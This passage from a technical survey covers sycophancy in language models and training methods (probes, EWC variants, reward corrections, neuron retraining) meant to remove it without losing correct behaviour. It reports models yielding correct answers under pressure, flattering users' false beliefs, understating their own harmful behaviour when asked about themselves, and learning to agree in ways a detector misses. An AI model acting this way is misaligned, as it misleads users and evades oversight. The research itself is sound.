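A model's internal values might supply the missing verdicts with little effort. A probe is a small classifier that reads these values and predicts something about the model's answer, such as whether it is true. Probes look most promising for sycophancy, where the model often gives a wrong answer even though it can produce the right one. Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B that identified sycophantic and genuine agreement almost perfectly on simple arithmetic. They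 tested only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so the result doesn't extend to questions that the model gets wrong even without that influence.

The value of a probe trained on known answers depends on how well it judges new ones. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three small models on 20,000 trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to detect whether that label was correct, so that the probes could not rely on cues such as the length of the answer. On two new sets of questions, the probes scored a correct label higher than an incorrect one 57% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores for correct and incorrect labels follow bell curves of equal width, even a probe at 74% would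 misjudge about a third of cases. An anchor that relied on these probes would protect many errors and leave many correct answers unprotected.

Other results suggest that larger training sets alone will not fix this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the direction separating true from false differs between tasks, so probes generally fail on tasks they weren't trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes are also sensitive to a task's difficulty. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true.

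Cheang and colleagues show which errors are likely to go undetected. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name next to Chicago may say he was born there. It produces this error by the same internal process as the correct statement that he worked there, so its internal states look similar in both cases. Probes on LLaMA-3-8B ranked correct answers above errors of this kind only 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for errors without such an association. The model's own probability for its answer distinguished the associated errors from correct answers no better than chance. These errors were also more common for well-known subjects, which users are more likely to ask about.

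Some methods that look for truth inside a model without using labels can find a more prominent feature instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The methods performed worse when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. On political statements, most of the methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked for factual accuracy. If an anchor relied on a method with this weakness to judge correctness, the method could mark agreement with the user as correct, and the anchor would then protect the fault the developer wanted to remove.

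Asking the model about itself works no better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in various subjects. The correlation between these predictions and the models' measured behaviour was 0.03, mostly because the models predicted that they would never do it. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at describing themselves than smaller models. Models also reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

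Better questions can draw out some information about when a model will fail. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about several aspects of 38 tasks. In most settings, the models' ratings of the effort a task required and of their own ability predicted failure at least as well as their stated confidence. But giving a model feedback on its performance may not be enough for it to assess itself reliably. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models could accurately repeat performance figures supplied to them but still struggled to judge their abilities from experience, which can include wrong feedback.

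Miscalibration is the hardest case for self-judgment because the model's confidence, which is used to judge its answers, is itself unreliable. Suppose an anchor protects every answer that the reference model gives with at least 90% confidence. If the model is 95% confident on every question but only 75% accurate, the anchor protects all its answers, including the quarter that are wrong. It also preserves the model's excess confidence. Internal signals are probably most useful for selecting which answers a person or an independent checker should examine.

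### Errors worth keeping

Sometimes a developer should keep an error. Suppose a program measures tumours on scans as 2 mm too large, and a clinic subtracts 2 mm from every reading. If an update corrected the program without warning, the clinic would record every tumour as 2 mm too small. Yan and colleagues note that mistakes a new model introduces can break the software that processes its outputs, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall. In their comparison, the older AlexNet was right and the newer, much more accurate ResNet-152 was wrong on about 3% of test images.

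Predictability matters most in systems that have passed a safety check, because retraining can invalidate the result. Gaurav, Vernekar and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Continual Learning Strategies for Safer Classifers*, looked for ways to make classifiers safer as they learn new tasks. Gaurav (2020), in *Safety-Oriented Stability Biases for Continual Learning*, argues that a system validated before deployment must retain its validated knowledge. But validated knowledge is mostly correct behaviour, so this argument supports keeping errors only where other people or machines have adapted to them. *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (2024) requires every update to strictly preserve the model's existing capabilities, which leaves room to correct its mistakes.

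*Technical Note*, an early paper on bias and stability in machine learning, points out that a slight bias away from the right answer can be a net benefit if it makes a system's results sufficiently more consistent. It adds that stability has little value by itself, since a program that always gives the same output is perfectly stable.

This argument is a weak reason to preserve sycophancy. A clinic can subtract 2 mm, but a user can't correct for a model that gives in on the fifth objection in one conversation and on the twelfth in another. The argument also covers only errors that somebody knows about, and EWC preserves unknown errors too. A correctness-aware anchor can allow for the clinic's case if its verdicts record whether to keep a behaviour rather than whether an answer is true. The developer would then mark the 2 mm error for keeping and remove the mark once the clinic is ready to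 change its procedure.

### Values without an agreed answer

Many questions put to a language model have no answer key. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, where a model stops correcting a false claim and accepts it, from opinion sycophancy, where it moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's view. On a topic like the death penalty, there is no agreed truth to check that view against. Calling the model's behaviour "correct" then means that someone approves of it, and the developer should record who.

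A judge can still assess how the model reached its reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user reveals a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the reply becomes less intellectually honest as a result. Under this definition, sympathy with someone who wants to leave a job is acceptable, but praising the plan without grounds or leaving out an obvious risk is not. Two judges who disagree about whether the person should leave might agree that the reply omitted the risk. Verdicts on omissions and unfounded praise depend less on shared values than verdicts on the advice itself, although judges can disagree about which risks are obvious.

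Shapira and colleagues suspect that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may reward agreement with their own misconception. They have not tested this, but having someone else rate the replies is an inexpensive precaution, though it doesn't help if the other rater shares the misconception.

The model cannot work out for itself what the judge would endorse. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. A company's policy on political neutrality is less arbitrary, but the company still has to supply examples of it. Canavan and colleagues mixed political value statements with mathematics solutions to see whether methods would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate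 scores to the political statements. None did so reliably, so the developer has to mark which questions have no agreed answer.

Judges who disagree about facts can pool their verdicts. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. If they all favor answers that agree with them, their mistakes are not independent and the majority will share the bias. On a question of values, a majority shows only what most of the panel prefers, and a different panel might prefer something else.

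When judges disagree about values, it is safer to treat the divided vote as no verdict and apply the default protection, unless someone responsible for the model decides. Setting $c_n$ to the share of judges who endorse the behaviour would instead give a three-to-two vote 60% of full protection, the same as if all five judges were 60% sure about a fact. More evidence could settle doubts about a fact without settling a dispute over the death penalty. The developer should keep the individual votes as well as the result, because a new panel or a change of policy may require different weights.

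## Methods that separate what to keep from what to change

Several published methods meet some of the six requirements for a correctness-aware anchor, but none meets them all. Some use verdicts to decide which of the old model's answers to copy. Others build the verdict into the reward, the reference data or the choice of which parts of the network may change. Two methods use Fisher weights to remove or loosen old behaviour instead of protecting it.

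### Copying the old model where it was right

Yan and colleagues, who studied the new mistakes that updates to image classifiers introduce, point out that weight consolidation, the approach EWC belongs to, keeps a new model close to an old one "regardless of whether they are correct or not". Their alternative, focal distillation, is the method described earlier that matches the old model's outputs, with more weight where the old model was right. It adds this term to the usual training loss:

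$$\sum_n \big[a + b\,c_n\big]\; D\big(h_\theta(x_n),\, h_{\theta^*}(x_n)\big)$$

The verdict $c_n$ is 1 if the old model's answer to training example $n$ matches the label and 0 if not. $D$ measures the distance between the new and old models' outputs, and the version that worked best uses the squared difference between their logits. Every example gets weight $a$, plus $b$ if the old model got it right. Focal distillation is designed to favour correct answers, whereas logits reversal does so only as a side effect, and mainly when there are two possible answers.

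If the term matches probabilities and uses honest verdicts, setting $a = 0$ would make it constrain the honest model but not the flattering one. The flattering model's usual answer is wrong, so its agreement with false beliefs can fall from 80% to 20%. The honest model's usual answer is right, so the term limits how far flattering data can move it. Its agreement would still rise from 20% to 50% with $b = 1$, but only to 32% with $b = 4$. Raising $b$ therefore limits the drift without slowing the correction, which raising λ in EWC cannot do. The verdicts would have to come from outside the new data, though. Focal distillation takes them from the training labels, and flattering labels would mark the honest answers as wrong.

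In the ImageNet test described earlier, focal distillation suppressed corrections about as much as new mistakes. It cut the share of images that only the new network got wrong from 6.44% to 2.35%, but the share that only the new network got right also fell, from 6.39% to 2.12%. The second pair of figures is calculated from the first pair and the overall error rates, which were 30.24% for the old network, 30.29% for the new network without focal distillation, and 30.47% with it.

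This is partly because the old and new networks had the same structure and training data, which left overall accuracy little room to rise. If accuracy stays constant, the new network must make as many new mistakes as it corrects old ones. An update that adds better data would be a fairer test of whether focal distillation lets the new network correct old errors.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied updates that add data. They fine-tuned text classifiers on the enlarged dataset, then averaged the old and new parameters. One version weights the average by the empirical Fisher:

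$$\theta_i = \frac{\alpha F_i\,\theta_i^* + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^{\text{new}}}{\alpha F_i + (1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the old model. Averaging reduced new mistakes by up to a factor of three while keeping the accuracy gained from the new data. But the formula doesn't account for whether the old model's answers were correct. Each parameter keeps a fraction $1/(1 + \lambda F_i)$ of its movement, with $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. This is the one-parameter EWC formula with $h = 1$. The average therefore undoes part of every change, whether it was a correction or a mistake. An old mistake that returns isn't counted as a new one, so it would appear only in overall accuracy.

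### Preserving answers while teaching abstention

A developer can guarantee that a model keeps its correct answers by leaving the model itself unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, used this approach with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Zhang wanted it to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer, without losing answers it already got right.

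ReFrain trains a probe to estimate from the model's logits whether a question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The verdicts come from labelled questions that the developer sets aside to choose the threshold. The developer picks the highest threshold that loses no more than a set share of the correct answers, such as zero or 0.5%. The table gives results on new images, with 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

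| Method | Correct abstentions | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, zero losses in calibration | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses in calibration | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| Same probe, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on abstention examples | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |

The difference between ReFrain and the default threshold comes entirely from the verdicts used to set it. In a further test on 912 answerable questions about diagrams, neither ReFrain setting lost a correct answer. ReFrain's weakness, shown in the last column, is that it can replace a wrong answer to an answerable question only with "none of the above", which is also wrong. Fine-tuning repaired some errors but lost more than four times as many correct answers.

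### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues derived how much preference training increases sycophancy. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution weights each of the reference model's replies by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward. Suppose the prompt states a false belief and the reference model agrees with probability $a$. Adding up the agreeing replies and the correcting ones gives the new probability of agreeing, $a'$:

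$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

As in the earlier reward rule, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing and correcting replies. If the model initially agrees 30% of the time and $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, the odds of agreeing double from 0.43 to 0.86, so it then agrees 46% of the time.

The same result can be written as a change in probability:

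$$a' - a = \frac{a(1-a)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0}$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is also the true Fisher weight in the one-parameter examples. It is close to zero when the model is confident, so a model that agrees 1% of the time would agree only about 2% of the time if its odds of agreeing doubled. Preference training therefore has the most effect on false beliefs that the model already accepts some of the time.

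A few highly rewarded replies can matter more than the average one, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials. Suppose every correcting reply earns 0 points, while nine in ten agreeing replies earn −1 and the tenth, which is more charming, earns 3. Agreeing replies then earn less on average, at −0.6. With a strong KL penalty, β = 10, training lowers agreement from 30% to 29%. With a weaker penalty, β = 1, the charming replies raise $m_1$ enough that agreement rises to 50%. A developer who finds no problem after light training could therefore still find one after heavier training.

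The rewards come from raters' choices between pairs of replies. Most reward models are built on the assumption that the log odds of a rater preferring one reply to another equal the difference between their rewards. If the raters' choices fit this assumption, agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds of preferring the agreeing reply are positive. The kind of reply that wins more often can therefore have the lower average reward. If agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log odds are −0.09, so correcting replies get a slightly higher average reward.

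Balancing the opinions in the training prompts doesn't remove this bias. Raters who favour agreement with the user will reward it on both sides of an argument, and the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory by sampling several replies to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. They had already used replies from a different model to divide the prompts by whether agreement or correction earned more reward on average. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts that favored agreement and fell on those that favored correction, as predicted. The experiment selected among finished replies and did not train a model.

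### The smallest reward correction

The one-sided rule from Shapira and colleagues deducts $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief, when that amount is positive. In the example where agreement rises from 30% to 46%, β = 1 gives a deduction of ln 2, or about 0.69 points. This halves the odds of agreeing and returns agreement to 30%.

The rule limits only the total probability of agreeing. The deduction is the same for all agreeing replies to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which of them training favours, and training can still make replies clearer or kinder.

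When the limit applies, the model keeps all of the reference model's sycophancy, so in the example it still accepts 30% of the false beliefs. The 0.69-point deduction is the smallest that prevents an increase. A developer who wanted to lower the rate to 10% would have to choose that target and deduct 2.04 points instead.

Calculating a separate deduction for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the deductions may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single deduction that keeps average agreement from rising. Agreement can still rise on particular prompts. Suppose a model starts at 30% agreement on two prompts, and preference training would quadruple the odds of agreement on the first and leave the second unchanged. A shared deduction of about 0.79 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 44% on the first prompt and falls to 16% on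 the second.

Both forms depend on detecting agreement, which is hard to do reliably. Agreement is often implicit, as when a reply accepts a question's framing without endorsing it. Training against an imperfect detector can also teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Choosing the reference data

A developer can also separate what to keep from what to change by choosing which inputs the anchor covers. *Act on What You See*, the robot study, computes Fisher weights from safe video frames only. It counts a frame as dangerous if the measured distance between the recorded robot and an obstacle falls to 0.3 metres or less during the next second.

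The full method reduced near-collisions from 2,460 to 334 in 4,902 test frames. Performance on safe frames deteriorated by 3.6% with EWC and by 25% without it. However, giving the part of the network that chooses actions direct access to a middle layer did more than EWC to preserve the robot's social behaviour. After the first stage of training, the robot gave a person more room than an object in the same position in 96% of test pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage reduced this to 41%. Direct access without EWC kept it at 74%, and the complete method kept it at 93%.

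The verdict applies to the situation rather than the model's behaviour in it, so if the model moves rudely in a safe frame, the penalty protects that rude movement. The evaluation counts any approach within 0.6 metres as a near-collision, but the training labels treat a future distance of 0.4 metres as normal, so the penalty could also protect some behaviour that the evaluation counts as a fault.

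A KL penalty can be selective in the same way. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied one only to a small set of prompts on which they wanted to preserve the initial model's behaviour. In one experiment, they trained Gemma-2b-it, a small language model, on greatest common divisor problems in which some simulated users proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine.

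To prevent this, Azarbal and colleagues added examples in which an assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. Across their experiments, mixing these into the training data did not reliably prevent the unwanted behaviour, and giving them more weight reduced performance on the task. A KL penalty on the same kind of data gave a better trade-off. This may fit the results of Yan and colleagues, who found an old model's outputs more useful than labels.

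Gradient projection gave the best trade-off in the sycophancy experiment. As Azarbal and colleagues describe their version, it removes the part of each training step that would raise or lower the loss on the alignment examples, so it would also block improvements on those examples. A-GEM removes that part only if it would raise the loss.

The results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. A developer would therefore need examples close to every kind of question on which the fault might appear. If the initial model was already sycophantic about capital cities, the KL penalty would preserve that behaviour.

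### Retraining selected neurons

Another approach limits which weights the correction can change. One version, for image classifiers, retrains only the last layer on balanced data. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) retrained about 3% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and froze the rest.

To find these neurons, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list in which only a few entries are active at a time. They trained a probe on these entries to distinguish sycophantic replies from others, then traced its largest weights back to neurons. The training data paired prompts that contain false beliefs with replies that do not accept them. Google's Gemini wrote the replies, and a language model judged whether they were sycophantic. The loss also included a KL penalty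 for diverging from a clean model.

Each question in the main tests has two answers, one of which matches the user's stated view. The table shows how often the models chose that answer.

| Subject | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.26% | 50.00% | 98.59% | 83.36% |
| Philosophy | 90.35% | 50.15% | 98.71% | 60.81% |
| Politics | 50.22% | 79.60% | 74.20% | 86.13% |

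In both models, the method greatly reduced sycophancy on philosophy and language-processing research but increased it on politics. The paper's text lists politics among the improvements, but its figures show an increase. Fine-tuning the smaller model on synthetic examples that separate facts from opinions did not increase sycophancy on any of the three subjects. Sycophancy stayed at 49% on politics and fell to 49% on language-processing research, but only to 80% on philosophy.

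A score of 50% could also mean either that the model ignores the user's opinion or that it chooses almost at random. All the reported tests measure sycophancy, so they don't show whether freezing the other neurons preserved the models' general abilities. Freezing also preserves any fault that depends on neurons the probe did not select.

### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

Sometimes a fault can't be traced to any identifiable group of training examples. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied this problem using OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes much more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

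A language model acting as judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the DPO examples, and more often in rejected replies than in preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs made the trained model only slightly less sycophantic, probably because most of the preferred replies came from a large model and most of the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and the trained model may learn this difference from the pairs as a whole.

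Fel and colleagues therefore changed what the model could learn from the pairs. They collected 4,706 conversations in which the model answered an exam question correctly and a simulated user objected. It gave in 2,217 times and held firm 2,489 times. The difference between its average internal values in the two groups gives a direction, $v$, associated with giving in. During DPO, they added the penalty

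$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle \nabla s(z),\, v\rangle\,\langle z,\, v\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the list of internal values at one layer, and $s$ measures how strongly the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one. The first factor is the rate at which $s$ changes as $z$ moves along $v$, and the second is the position of $z$ along $v$. Their product estimates how much the model's preference relies on that direction. The penalty allows the model to represent sycophancy internally but discourages it from preferring a reply because it is sycophantic.

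With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's gains on six tests of general ability. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data or changing the reward gave about as poor a tradeoff between ability and sycophancy as lowering the learning rate.

Fel and colleagues replaced five consecutive layers of the ordinary DPO model with those from the model trained with the penalty. This achieved up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed the average ability score by no more than 0.6 percentage points. In this case at least, a small part of the network controlled sycophancy largely independently of the skills that DPO improved.

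Each verdict on whether the model gave in or held firm comes from the exam's answer key. Because the model's first answer was always right, no user in these conversations was right to object. The direction may therefore also capture a willingness to accept valid corrections. The main test counts how often the model changes its answer after a challenge, so a model that had started rejecting valid corrections would also score well.

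The direction can also shift during training, so Fel and colleagues recalculated it every ten steps in the run where they tracked it. The original direction became slightly worse at detecting replies that gave in, and the probability that it ranked one above a reply that held firm fell from 98.1% to 93.1%. A newly trained probe still separated them perfectly. Like the reward correction, the method prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce the level present before DPO.

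### Removing behaviour with Fisher weights

EWC uses Fisher weights to decide what to protect, but they can also help decide what to remove. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, used them against hallucination in models that answer from a supplied document. They first trained a copy of the model to hallucinate. They then subtracted the change this training had made, using two sets of empirical Fisher weights:

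$$\theta_i' = \frac{\lambda_0 F_i\,\theta_i^* - \lambda_1 F_i^-\,(\theta_i^- - \theta_i^*)}{\lambda_0 F_i + \lambda_1 F_i^-}$$

The hallucinating copy has parameters $\theta^-$ and Fisher weights $F^-$, and $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ set the strength of each side. A parameter that matters mainly to the original model stays close to its old value, while one that matters mainly to the hallucinating copy changes more.

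Suppose a parameter is 0.5 in the original model and 0.6 in the copy. The new value is 0.44 if $\lambda_0 F_i$ is nine times $\lambda_1 F_i^-$, and 0.2 if the two are equal. Simply reversing the change would give 0.4. The formula can go lower because the division also shrinks the original value, so it partly erases parameters that matter to hallucination.

Human annotators provided the verdicts in one dataset. For others, Daheim and colleagues created hallucinated examples by swapping in an unrelated document, so that the reply no longer matched its source. The table gives scores from an automatic hallucination detector, where lower is better, for a model with 250 million parameters.

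| Dataset | Before | Plain subtraction | With Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 24.3 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| DSTC11 (customer service with reviews) | 76.6 | 60.0 | 41.1 |
| DSTC9 (customer service) | 6.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The method reduced hallucination on all three datasets, but weighting did better than plain subtraction on only two. The models also copied more text from the source, and human judges found that more faithful versions generally followed up on the conversation less well. Daheim and colleagues reduced the copying by adding the change from a third model, trained on replies that paraphrase their source.

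A developer could try the same approach on sycophancy by training a copy of the model to flatter, then subtracting the resulting change in parameters. Parameters that affect both flattery and tact would have high weights on both sides of the formula. Their values would be a compromise, and the model would probably lose some tact along with the flattery.

### Active forgetting

AFEC, short for Active Forgetting with synaptic Expansion-Convergence, weakens EWC's hold when old knowledge makes a new task harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, first train a temporary copy of the network on the new task without an anchor. They then train the main network with the usual EWC loss plus a second penalty:

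$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i G_i\,(\theta_i-\phi_i)^2$$

This pulls each parameter towards $\phi_i$, its value in the temporary copy, according to $G_i$, its Fisher weight there. $\mu$ sets the overall strength of the pull.

On a series of 20 image tasks with little in common, average accuracy rose from 51.74% with EWC to 55.24% with AFEC, and the network forgot roughly as much with either method. On three series of Atari games, AFEC improved performance on new games by an average of 28% to 51% over EWC.

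AFEC is derived by choosing the amount of forgetting that makes the new data most probable. The new data is therefore the standard, and the method uses no judgement of whether the old behaviour was right. With λ and $\mu$ both equal to 1, the parameter in the one-parameter example moves two thirds of the way to its new value instead of half. The flattering model ends at 39% agreement instead of 50%, but the honest model trained on flattering data ends at 61%. AFEC therefore helps with corrections only when the developer already has reason to trust the new data over the old model.

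### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Source of the verdict | What it holds | What it leaves free | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Training labels | Outputs on examples the old model got right | Other outputs, if the basic weight is zero | Corrections fell along with new mistakes on ImageNet |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | None | Parameters with high Fisher weights | Parameters with low Fisher weights | Can restore old errors |
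| ReFrain | Labelled calibration questions | The whole answering model | Only the choice to abstain | Repairs no wrong answers |
| Reward correction | Agreement detector and known false beliefs | An upper limit on agreement | Any fall in agreement | Keeps existing sycophancy; no training test |
| EWC on safe frames | Measured distance to obstacles | Parameters used in safe situations | Parameters used only in danger | Protects faults in safe situations |
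| KL penalty on alignment data | The developer's choice of prompts | Outputs on those prompts | Outputs on unrelated prompts | Protects mainly related subjects |
| Neuron retraining | Judgements by a language model | All but about 3% of feed-forward neurons | The selected neurons | Increased political sycophancy |
| Reliance penalty | Exam answer key | Preferences that don't rely on the sycophancy direction | Other learning from the preference data | Keeps existing sycophancy; may encourage stubbornness |
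| Elastic Weight Removal | Human annotations or mismatched documents | Parameters important to the original model | Parameters important to the hallucinating copy | More copying, less cooperative replies |
| AFEC | None; trusts the new data | Parameters important to old tasks, less firmly than EWC | Parameters important to the new task | Also makes good behaviour easier to lose |
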